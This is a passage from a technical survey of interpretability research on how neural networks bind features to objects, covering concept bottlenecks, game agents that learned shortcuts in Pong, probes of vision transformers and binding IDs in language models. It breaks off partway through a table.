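Concept bottlenecks are often criticised for leaking, which means that a concept's score carries information about something other than that concept. Suppose a network gives "red" a score of 0.9 for red apples and 0.8 for red pears. A classifier that receives only colour scores could still use the difference to tell the fruits apart. A person who saw a score of 0.8 for "red" would have no reason to suspect that it also encodes shape.

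Leakage undermines the main argument for a bottleneck, because the decision no longer depends only on what the names mean. OCB, an object-centric version, can have a related problem because its boxes are rectangles. A box around a dog on a sofa also contains some of the sofa, so the description of the dog may include the sofa.

Researchers can remove the room for extra information by requiring every score to be 0 or 1, so that small differences in the score for "red" can't distinguish an apple from a pear. *Neural Concept Binder* takes a similar approach with concepts that a model learns from unlabelled images. Like SysBinder, it divides each slot into blocks, but it matches each block to a single stored concept instead of a mixture, which gives a discrete code.

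The codes let people inspect and revise what the model has learned. Someone could look at the objects that share a code, decide that it means "red", and merge it with another code that also means "red". People name the codes after training, and some codes may not fit any name. Discrete codes also only partly limit leakage, since one code could still stand for "red and round".

Discarding the strength of a concept can also lower accuracy. With seven boxes, OCB scored 4.8 points lower on SUN397 when it counted active concepts instead of adding their strengths, though it scored 2.6 points higher on Pascal VOC. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* attributes the lower SUN397 score to overfitting. The strengths might also carry legitimate shades of meaning, or leaked information, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

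A more basic problem is that a concept may not mean what its name suggests. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* cites Debole and colleagues (2025), who found that concepts taken from vision-language models can match experts' labels poorly even when the final classifications are accurate. The paper concedes that describing objects separately doesn't solve this, but argues that doing so makes the concepts easier to check. That is plausible, since a person can compare "wine glass" with one small box more easily than with a whole photograph.

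### A user study of object-based explanations

In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) asked people about the explanations given by their image classifier, OCEAN. OCEAN divides an image into slots, and two small networks then take turns selecting one. After each selection, the network that made it also predicts a class for the image. In the main version, the process ends when both networks predict the same class with more than 70% confidence, or when they reach the turn limit. The parts of the networks that predict the class receive only the selected slots, so those slots serve as the explanation.

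Participants saw explanations of decisions by OCEAN and other classifiers, and guessed which class the model had predicted. They also rated six statements from 1 to 5, including "The explanation was easy to interpret without prior technical knowledge". The other explanations marked the parts of an image that influenced a decision. Grad-CAM, for example, produces a heatmap, while LIME changes parts of the image and measures the effect. The images came from Multi-dSprites and from CLEVR-Hans7, whose scenes belong to seven classes defined by rules.

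| Explanation | Correct guesses, Multi-dSprites | Correct guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 96% | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM on a slot-based classifier | 85% | 81% | 3.2 |

This is some evidence of human understanding, since people could work out the model's answer from a few objects. But Teoh and colleagues don't report how many people took part, and three methods reached 100% on CLEVR-Hans7, so results on that dataset can't distinguish them. The participants also guessed the answer for the image that the explanation described, which is easier and less useful than predicting what the model would do with a new image.

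The classifier in the last row of the table also used slots, yet its explanations got the lowest ratings. Dividing an image into objects inside the network didn't make a heatmap easier to understand. People liked OCEAN, perhaps because it showed them a short list of whole objects.

Participants rated OCEAN 4.3 and LIME 4.2 on the statement that the explanation would help them identify errors or biases. They didn't have to identify any, so the study doesn't show that the explanations help people do this.

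OCEAN relied too heavily on an irrelevant property when classifying images from CLEVR-Hans3, a version with three classes. Its accuracy was 78.5% on images where the property went along with the class, and 52.6% on images where it didn't. An opaque classifier that used all the slots scored 86.6% and 85.6%, so OCEAN was less accurate and more dependent on the irrelevant property. Teoh and colleagues partly blame entangled slots, which mix properties such as colour, size and shape. An explanation that consists of a whole object can't reveal this fault, because it might show that the model used a cube, but not whether it used the cube's colour or its size.

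### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

A clearer example of named objects exposing a fault comes from Pong, an early video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. A player scores when the other misses. The Atari version ends when a player reaches 21 points, so the difference in score ranges from −21 to 21.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained game-playing agents called SCoBots by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A SCoBot makes decisions in three stages:

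1. It receives a list of objects with properties such as their position, size and colour. In these experiments, the list came from the game's memory, so the agent didn't have to find the objects in the image.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as their distance along each axis.
3. A decision tree compares these numbers with thresholds and chooses an action. Delfosse and colleagues first train a small neural network for this, then train the tree to imitate it.

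In a skiing game, for example, an agent decided to go right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. A person can trace such a decision from the action back to the objects. The formulas are also fixed, so training can't make them add hidden information to the numbers they output.

Delfosse and colleagues traced an agent's decision in Pong and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent seemed largely to ignore the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996, so an agent could play well by copying the opponent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

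Ordinary agents, which learn from pixels, had the same fault, but heatmaps of their decisions didn't reveal it. The heatmaps highlighted the ball and both paddles, all of which a good player would use to reach the ball and hit it past the opponent. A heatmap shows only which parts of the image matter, so an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's position can produce the same map as one that aims past the opponent.

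To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. An agent that relied on the ball should have coped, but both the ordinary agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play. This is good evidence that the agents' decisions causally depended on seeing the opponent, because the failure had been predicted from the decision tree.

Delfosse and colleagues corrected this by simply removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting agent could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent. It won points with steep shots that were hard for the opponent to reach, so it didn't need the opponent's position. They report that giving the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball also worked.

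They call such changes guidance, and also tried them in other games. The table shows average scores in the original games:

| Game | SCoBot | SCoBot with guidance | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the correction hardly changed the score in the original game, so no one could have found the fault, or confirmed that it was gone, from the score alone. In Boxing, the agent did worse after people removed concepts they considered unimportant, which shows a risk of human guidance.

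The improvements in Kangaroo and Skiing are weaker evidence for interpretability. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey, but the agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys because this earned more points, which anyone watching the game could see. Named objects still helped fix this, because they made it easy to write a new reward for moving towards the joey. But people can also write bad rewards. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded the agent for its position relative to a pair of flags, and it learned to stop between them, so they had to add a reward for speed.

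### Ordinary agents in altered games

Later experiments showed how widespread the Pong fault was. They mostly used a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. This should make the game easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, found that an ordinary agent's score fell from 16.0 in the original game to −12.6 in this version. An agent trained on the altered version scored 18.1, so the game was still winnable. Human players did much worse than the ordinary agent in the original game, scoring −13.7, but the change didn't hurt them, and they scored −12.2 in the altered version.

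Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of ordinary agent in the same version:

| Agent | Original Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA, which had a more complex network, lost only three points, so learning from pixels doesn't always lead to this shortcut.

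They also compared agents with about 130 people on altered versions of 15 games. People did better in 13 of the altered games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10. SCoBots held up better than the ordinary agents, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 games. Changes of colour barely affected the agents that received objects instead of pixels, whereas making the player red in Boxing reduced an ordinary PPO agent's score from 99 to −1. But most changes to the rules or to how objects moved still greatly reduced the object-based agents' scores.

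Separating objects therefore doesn't prevent shortcuts. The original SCoBot still learned to follow the opponent, and Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) point out in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* that describing the ball and the paddle separately doesn't break the correlation between them. Their own tool, which looks for equations that describe how a game works, made a similar mistake. Its equation had the opponent's paddle moving at the ball's vertical speed, because this simple rule fits most frames. They suggest that the tool could correct itself by changing the ball's speed and checking whether this directly changes the paddle's movement.

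The strongest evidence against a general benefit from named objects comes from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They used the same algorithm to train three groups of agents, one on ordinary images, one on images with everything except the objects blacked out, and one on lists of the objects' properties.

| Input | Original Pong | Opponent stops after returning the ball |
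|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 21 | −4 |
| Image showing only the objects | 21 | 20 |
| List of objects and properties | 21 | −21 |

The agents given the list got the worst possible score, while the scores of those given the masked images barely declined. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the masked images encourage reliance on the ball because the network detects patterns in small regions, and the ball is next to the paddle when it bounces. In a list, the opponent's height is as easy to use as the ball's.

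Masking didn't always work, however. In an altered version of River Raid, a game about flying along a river, agents scored 6,689 with ordinary images and 2,904 with masked images, which left out the river.

These results concern robustness, which is different from interpretability. The agents with masked images avoided the shortcut, but their decisions were still hidden in a neural network. The SCoBot took the shortcut, but its decision tree let people notice this.

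### Was it the binding, the names or the tree?

The Pong case demonstrates fault-finding better than the earlier examples from phase networks or slots. People found a previously unknown fault by reading the agent's decisions, then confirmed and corrected it. Retraining on altered games might also have fixed the fault, but only once someone knew which part of the game to alter. The discovery also led them to find the same fault in opaque agents, so a readable model can be useful even if nobody intends to deploy it.

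But it isn't clear that binding helped reveal the shortcut. Pong has one ball, one opponent and one player, and the game's memory supplied a position for each, so the agent never had to work out which position belonged to which object. A fixed list with labels such as "ball height" and "opponent height" would have been enough.

The names and the decision tree probably contributed more. Without names, a reader would see only that the action depended on the difference between two numbers, and would have to find out what they measured. If a neural network replaced the tree, the reader would have to work out how it used the named numbers. The fixed formulas also helped the tree. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects, the trees did worse in six of nine games. The neural networks did noticeably worse in only one, since they could compute the relations themselves.

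An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by hiding known faults in several agents and asking people to find them. Some people would see separate objects without names, others named features without their pairings, and others both. The games would need several similar objects, such as the ten cars in Freeway, so that the pairings mattered. None of these studies made this comparison.

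It is also uncertain how well the method would work if an agent had to find the objects itself. Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by dropping 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels. This noticeably harmed the agents only in Kangaroo, but they ran this test on neural networks rather than decision trees. The simulated errors also never gave one object's position or colour to another, which is the mistake a detector would make if it failed at binding.

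## Pretrained vision transformers that learn which patches belong together

Unlike the game agents, which received their objects from the game's memory, a vision transformer receives only a grid of image patches, usually with no information about which patches belong to the same object. It might learn to group them anyway, because the grouping could help it interpret each patch. Li, Salehi and colleagues, in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained models encode this grouping.

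### A probe for pairs of patches

Each patch has its own token, so grouping patches means relating tokens to each other. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes on pairs of patches, keeping the vision model frozen. A probe receives the vectors *x* and *y* of two patches from the same layer and outputs the probability that they belong to the same object. The images came from ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. In most pairs, the patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicts "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

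They compared several kinds of probe. Here *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *b* is a learned offset:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad&\sigma(w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b)\\
\text{diagonal quadratic:}\quad&\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,x_i y_i+b\Big)\\
\text{full quadratic:}\quad&\sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b)\\
\text{class-based:}\quad&p\cdot q,\ \text{ where } p=\mathrm{softmax}(Cx+c),\ q=\mathrm{softmax}(Cy+c)
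\end{aligned}$$

The linear probe scores each patch separately and adds the two scores. It could learn that patches of sky tend to match other patches, because sky often fills much of a photograph, but it can't compare one patch with another. The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies each entry of *x* by the corresponding entry of *y*. The full quadratic probe can also multiply entries in different positions. Its matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ project the patches into a smaller space, and they differ only in the signs of some rows, so the order of the patches doesn't matter.

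Suppose the two entries of a patch's vector add up to 1 for the apple and −1 for the pear. Two apple patches might be (1,0) and (0,1), and a pear patch might be (0,−1). The diagonal products are both 0 whether the first apple patch is paired with the second or with the pear patch, so a diagonal probe can't distinguish the two pairs. A full quadratic probe can compute (*x*₁+*x*₂)(*y*₁+*y*₂), which is 1 for the first pair and −1 for the second.

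The class-based probe first estimates what each patch shows. If it assigns a 90% probability to "car" for each of two patches, the pair's score is at least 0.81, even if the patches belong to different cars. Another version assigns each patch to an individual object instead of a class.

In DINOv2-Large, a successor to DINO, the full quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards and reached 90.2%. It clearly beat the linear probe, which means that much of the signal lies in products of entries. It also beat the diagonal probe, which suggests that the signal is spread across many dimensions, and the class-based probe, which suggests that the model encodes more than the kind of object. Simple measures of similarity between the two vectors did worse too.

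### Training matters more than size

Li and colleagues then applied the quadratic probe to other models. MAE is a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches.

| Model | Training task | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Match different views of an image | 86.7% |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% |
| Supervised transformer | Predict ImageNet labels | 84.2% |
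| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

MAE scored slightly worse than a simple baseline that applied one threshold to the distance between patch embeddings and was right 77.2% of the time. The last three models have about the same size and general architecture as DINOv2-Large, so the training task probably explains much of the difference. DINOv2 learns to give consistent outputs for different crops of the same image, which may reward it for finding features that the parts of an object share. These comparisons don't test that explanation directly.

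### Large objects and identical cars

Singal, who found that the signal fades with distance, also compared objects of different sizes. The probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs in objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% in objects covering 64 or more. Distance explains most of this, because the results were similar for objects of different sizes when the patches were equally far apart. The probability that the probe assigns to "same object" at a distance of *d* patches roughly follows

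$$P(d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c.$$

On COCO photographs, *λ* was about 5.5 for DINOv3, the next model in the series, so the part of the signal that fades loses almost two thirds of its strength every 5.5 patches. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. A map of the probe's answers can therefore show a bus as several objects.

The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points less accurate at separating two objects when they belonged to the same class. Ordinary similarity between the vectors produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar appearance doesn't fully explain the probe's drop in accuracy.

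Li and colleagues applied a probe to DINOv2-Large on an image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make, and a red boat. In the middle layers, the probe mostly distinguished the individual cars. In later layers, it increasingly treated all of them as one object. The model also loses precise information about position in those layers, which could explain the change, because only position can distinguish two patches that look identical. Li and colleagues prove that an attention layer gives the same output for two tokens with the same content and the same position code. The last layer may therefore be a poor choice for reading individual objects from such a model.

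### Shuffling the binding signal

To isolate the signal, Li and colleagues assumed that each patch's vector is the sum of two parts, *h = f + b*, where *f* describes the patch's features and *b* marks what it belongs with. They made an image with four copies of a car, each aligned in the same way with the patch grid, and subtracted the vectors of matching patches. The features should largely cancel, leaving the difference between the binding parts:

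$$h_A-h_B\approx b_A-b_B.$$

Subtracting the first car's representation from each of the others produced three separate clusters. These were visible in just three dimensions, so the binding signal seems to occupy a small part of the representation space. But the copies of the car also differ in position, and this method counts any difference in position as binding, so the clusters may partly reflect where each car is.

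Ordinary photographs rarely contain identical patches, so for these they used the trained quadratic probe to pick out the binding part. They then shuffled this part among the patches at layer 18 rather than deleting it. The first two rows below show the overlap between predicted and true regions. The last row shows part of DINO's original training loss, where lower is better.

| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | Fully shuffled |
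|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation by class | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| Segmentation by individual object | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| Training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Full shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by a fifth but the score for classes by only a ninth, as we would expect if the shuffled part helps to separate objects. The reverse experiment also fits this explanation. When the researchers gave every patch the average binding vector of its true object, the score for individual objects rose to 37.0%, while the score for classes fell slightly to 43.6%.

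This suggests that the model uses the binding signal. However, the researchers retrained the segmentation layer for each condition, so the segmentation scores mainly measure what a new layer can extract. The rise in the training loss is more direct evidence that the original network relies on whatever they shuffled, but shuffling any large part of the activations might do similar damage. Shuffling an equally large part outside the binding signal would control for this. A stricter test would give one apple patch the pear's binding vector and check whether the model then treats it as part of the pear.

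A transformer computes attention scores by multiplying entries of two tokens' vectors, much as the quadratic probe does, so attention could use the signal about which patches belong together to route information. In a test image, attention in the middle layers correlated with the probe's predictions, but only weakly (0.16 and 0.20).

### Measuring binding in bits

Knowing which patches form an object is different from knowing that the apple is red. The binding information that Huang and colleagues defined covers this second kind. It is the uncertainty about the objects, minus what remains after seeing the representation *Z*:

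$$I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z).$$

Researchers can calculate *H(O)* from the way they generate the images. To estimate *H(O|Z)*, they train a probe to predict the objects. Its loss on each image is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and its average loss is

$$L=H(O\mid Z)+D,$$

where *D* measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones. *D* can't be negative, which is why a poor probe finds too little.

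With the two equally likely fruit scenes, *H(O)* is 1 bit. A probe that always gives each scene a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, so it finds no binding information. One that always gives the correct scene a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so it finds 0.85 bits.

The stricter measure, *I(O;Z|F)*, requires a second probe to estimate the feature information that researchers subtract. If this probe is weak, they subtract too little and overestimate the binding information beyond features.

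Huang and colleagues also prove that binding information can't increase from one layer to the next, because each layer computes its output from the one before. So when binding "emerges" in a middle layer, the model has put information that was already in the image into a form that a simple probe can decode. For interpretability, the amount a simple probe can decode may therefore matter more than the total.

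### Eight colours and eight shapes

For their main test, Huang and colleagues drew images using eight colours and eight shapes, which allow 64 kinds of object. For each image, they chose six colours and six shapes at random, which allow 36 combinations. They placed 18 of these in the image without overlap, and every chosen colour and shape appeared at least once. Knowing which colours and shapes are present therefore still leaves many possible pairings. In the test images, the uncertainty about the objects was 39.9 bits, of which only 7.0 were about which features were present.

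Those 39.9 bits correspond to about a trillion possible lists of objects, too many to treat each as a separate answer. The researchers instead had probes answer yes-or-no questions about one object at a time, such as "is there a red square?", and gave each probe the correct answers to the earlier questions. The probes' losses add up to the loss for the whole list.

They applied these probes to DINOv2-Large. Its summary token is a single vector that represents the whole image. For the patch tokens, they used an attention probe, which gives each patch a learned weight and then applies a quadratic readout.

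| Representation | Probe | Information about objects | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Deep network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The linear probe's loss was 34.2 bits, so it found 39.9 − 34.2 = 5.7 bits about the objects. But the summary token also gave 5.4 bits about the features, which leaves only 0.3 bits about how to pair them. Even that may be an artefact, because it drops to about zero if we use the slightly better feature estimate from the deep network.

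A researcher using only a linear probe would conclude that the summary token encodes the colours and shapes but almost nothing about their pairings. The quadratic probe recovered 12.5 bits about the pairings from the same vector. Linear tools can therefore miss binding that is present in a representation. This matters because much of interpretability research involves looking for directions, and reading a direction means computing a weighted sum.

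The quadratic information was also fairly orderly. Huang and colleagues trained another probe with one matrix for each colour and one for each shape, so it had to reuse these parts across objects. It tested for a red square by taking the dot product of the "red" and "square" readings. This probe lost only 2.4 bits compared with one that learned each of the 64 objects separately, so someone who has worked out 16 readings can recover much of what the vector holds about 64 kinds of object. This structure resembles the common format of a tensor product representation.

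### What gets lost in the summary

The patch tokens did much better, partly because the objects in these images don't overlap, so a patch that covers a red square can describe it without confusing it with another object. The attention probe almost always gave the most weight to a patch of the target object. This is binding by location, which is harder in a crowded scene. In computer-generated scenes where a lower camera made objects hide each other, the binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. That test used the summary token together with the average of the patch tokens.

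*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) found a larger gap in SigLIP, which, like CLIP, is trained on images and text. The probes had to identify the colour and shape of one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The researchers then swapped the target's colour or shape with that of another object, which kept the overall list of colours and shapes the same. They counted an answer as correct only if the probe was right on both the original and the altered image. Guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

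Probes scored 3.2% on the summary vector and 3.5% on the average of the patches. A probe that learned which of those patches to focus on scored 93.5%. All of the probes were almost perfect when the target appeared alone, so the summary vector could represent a single object but lost information about the target when many other objects were present.

Averaging explains much of the loss. If a change to the target affects *M* of the *N* patches, the average moves by only *M/N* of the typical change in those patches. The image had 729 patches, so a change to four of them would be diluted to about half a per cent of its size. Changes to the other objects also affect the average and can easily mask the change to the target.

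The gap was smaller in photographs, where the probes had to give the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below. A probe on the summary vector scored 3.8%, one that used the question to select a location scored 17.0%, and one given the object's true location scored 33.0%. Some of the remaining errors probably come from unreliable colour labels.

### When a linear probe is enough

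Linear probes can sometimes detect binding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained a linear probe for each kind of object to name its colour from CLIP's single vector for the image. In scenes with two objects and eight possible colours, the probes were right 96% of the time. Someone who knew both colours but not which object had which would be right only about half the time. The probes also worked on combinations of colour and shape that hadn't appeared in training, so they couldn't have just memorised the pairs.

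With more objects, their accuracy gradually fell to about 60%. This fits the result from Huang and colleagues, whose images contained 18 objects that shared colours and shapes. But the two experiments used different models and tested different questions, so crowding may not be the only reason their results differ. A linear probe is a reasonable first test for binding in simple scenes, but if it fails in a crowded scene, that is weak evidence that binding is missing.

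One of Singal's probes is called "linear" because it computes a weighted sum, but the terms it sums are products of matching entries. This makes it the same as the diagonal quadratic probe above, so its success doesn't show that a truly linear probe would work.

### Attention heads that follow contours

These measurements don't explain how a model identifies which patches belong together. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) investigated whether continuity is part of the explanation. Continuity is the Gestalt principle that people tend to see pieces forming a smooth line as parts of the same thing.

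They generated images of two identical blobs lying close together, and trained quadratic probes to predict whether two patches came from the same blob. In control images, they rotated the blobs' patches or shuffled their locations within each blob, which broke the outlines but kept the colours. Across seven models, accuracy was 6 to 12 percentage points lower on the control images. In DINOv2, it was 98.7% for whole blobs and 87.2% for the controls, and guessing would give about 50%. The models therefore used the continuity of the outlines, but other cues such as closeness accounted for most of their accuracy above chance.

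A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each called a head. To find heads that follow outlines, the researchers slid one patch of a blob's edge gradually out of line and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours. They scored each head by comparing this with the attention the same patch received after being rotated, so a score of 8 means the patch received eight times as much attention when it completed the curve. Heads with high scores, which they call Gestalt continuity heads, appeared in every model, mostly in the first four layers. Their attention peaked when the edge lined up and fell as it moved out of line. Heads that scored highly on blobs also tended to score highly on open curves and photographs, with an average correlation of 0.66.

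The researchers then replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads before a given layer with their average values. In each model, they found a layer where this hurt the probe's performance more on whole blobs than on broken ones, and the effect was usually more specific than when they did the same to random heads. They call these results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". Their main comparison shows only the layer with the most specific effect for each model, so the effect may be less consistent than it looks. It also shows only that the heads contribute to the information the probe uses, not whether the model's own output depends on them.

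Still, this is the easiest part of the mechanism to understand so far. A person can grasp the claim that "this head attends along an unbroken edge" and test it by moving the edge.

MAE reached 99.0% on the blobs, the best score of all, despite doing badly on photographs. The blobs have a single colour and a clear outline, whereas an object in a photograph may have parts that look very different. MAE may be good at following edges but poor at connecting a dog's head to its back. Its low score on photographs doesn't show that it can't group patches at all.

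### The labels behind the probes

All of these probes depend on decisions people made beforehand. The same-object probe learns from outlines people drew, and different outlines might produce a different probe. Singal found that the probe groups a mug's handle with the mug as strongly as it groups other parts of the mug, but the labels already treated the mug as one object.

The measure of binding information needs a fixed list of features. If texture isn't on the list, the measure doesn't capture whether the model binds texture correctly. Two identical red squares count as one object unless position is on the list. Such lists are easy to write for coloured shapes but much harder for photographs.

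CLIP is a clear example of a model that doesn't reliably use information that can be decoded from its vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues could read colours from its image vectors with 96% accuracy, but CLIP did little better than chance at choosing between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped.

The probes could help people find faults. Huang and colleagues show a scene where their probe was unsure whether both a brown cylinder and a brown cube were present. Such uncertainty could warn people about doubtful pairings, but someone would first have to check that it predicts the errors of a model that uses the representation. These studies didn't test that, or whether a probe helps people understand or predict a model better.

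### The case for built-in structure

These results are relevant to the 2020 prediction by Greff and colleagues that scale alone was unlikely to produce object representations. They recommended inductive biases (assumptions built into a network that steer what it learns), such as the slots in Slot Attention.

DINOv2 has no such slots and was trained without object labels, but a probe can decode which patches it groups together with 90% accuracy. This is good evidence against the prediction that networks need special machinery for objects to learn grouping from raw images.

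It is weaker evidence that scale is enough. DINOv2-Giant scored slightly lower than DINOv2-Large, and MAE, a large transformer trained on a different task, learned a much weaker signal. Transformers also have useful built-in structure. They keep a separate token for each patch, mark its position, and compare tokens by multiplying their entries. The results suggest that this general structure can be enough for grouping when the training task rewards it, so Li and colleagues recommend better training objectives or small changes to transformers as an alternative to adding slots.

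But grouping patches does not provide the separate, reusable object representations that Greff and colleagues wanted. The same-object signal only relates pairs of patches, weakens across large objects and sometimes merges two cars. It is also less convenient to interpret than slots, which give a person one vector to inspect for each object. DINOv2 spreads an object over many of its 1,369 patch vectors, and finding out which ones belong together requires labelled images and a trained probe.

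## How language models tie attributes to entities

Language models face the binding problem whenever a text describes several things of the same kind. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model has to answer "Ann". Each word has its own token, so the model doesn't add the vectors for jam and pie together the way the simple feature code added those for the two fruits. But it still has to represent which name goes with which food. That pairing exists only in this text, so the model can't have learned it in training and must represent it in its activations.

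### A shared tag for each pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models mark each entity and its attribute with the same binding ID, a tag that doesn't depend on the words themselves. In "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", "Pete" and "jam" carry the first tag, and "Ann" and "pie" carry the second. To answer who loves pie, the model finds the name whose tag matches the one on "pie".

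They also proposed that the model attaches tags by simple addition. For an entity *e* and its attribute *a* in pair number *k*, the vectors would be

$$z_e=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad z_a=f_A(a)+b_A(k).$$

The *f* terms hold the content and the *b* terms hold the tag. Entities and attributes can use different vectors for the same tag, as long as the model can match them.

To test this, they gave LLaMA-30B texts that placed, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They first estimated the difference between the two tags. Over 500 samples, they subtracted the vector for the first country in a text from the vector for the second country in another, and averaged the results. The countries varied at random, so their content largely cancelled, which left

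$$\Delta_A=b_A(2)-b_A(1).$$

Adding this difference to "France" and subtracting it from "Thailand" should swap the tags but leave the countries alone. The model should then place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names should do the same, and swapping both sets of tags should restore the original answers. The table shows how often the model still preferred the answer that fitted the original text:

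| Tags swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| On the countries | 0% | 3% |
| On the names | 0% | 1% |
| On both | 97% | 99% |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently ranked the other person's city higher, as predicted. If the swap had only made its answers random, it would have scored about 50%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The swap changed only the pairing, so it provides the direct test of causal use that was missing for the phase networks.

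Tags estimated from one task also worked on another. In a version with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about the 33% expected from guessing. Adding tags from a task about fruit raised accuracy to 80%, and adding tags from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags.

Mixtures of tags also worked as tags, so there is no fixed list of them. When two entity-attribute pairs had very similar tags, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. Like a phase, a tag is informative only in comparison with the other tags in the same text. Models don't always use tags, and Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound entities to attributes directly.

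### Tags that encode order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the vectors also record the order of the pairs. They used texts with seven pairs, each an object and the box that held it. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They then looked for the directions along which the vectors for the boxes varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the boxes lined up along one direction in the order they appeared in the text.

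Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer from "coffee" to "stone", then to "map", and on down the list. The steps were slightly uneven. In this example, two steps and three steps both gave "map", and no number of steps gave "coat", the fourth object. Dai and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia. (Vision-language models have comparable tags for positions in an image, which the next section discusses.)

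Order here means a pair's rank in the list, not how many words come before it. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler words, which move a pair later in the text without changing its rank.

The distinction matters because Feng and Steinhardt reported that binding doesn't depend on position. When they gradually moved the two names past each other, the model's answers hardly changed. But they moved the names after the model had already tagged them, so each tag could still record the pair's rank from when the model first processed it.

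### Three ways to find the answer

These experiments suggest that the model works out that "pie" is in the second pair, then retrieves the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) calls this the positional mechanism and finds that it becomes unreliable in longer lists. The paper also identifies two other mechanisms. The lexical mechanism searches for the pair that contains the word in the question, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer straight to the answer word.

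All three normally lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed texts that separate them:

- First text: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The answer is tea.
- Second text: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The answer is pie.

They ran the model on both texts. In a layer where the last token already held the information needed to find the answer, but not yet the answer itself, they replaced the first text's vector with the second's. The model then had to use the second text's search information in the first text, and each mechanism predicts a different result:

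| Mechanism | Information from the second text | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Look in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | Look for the pair with Ann | ale |
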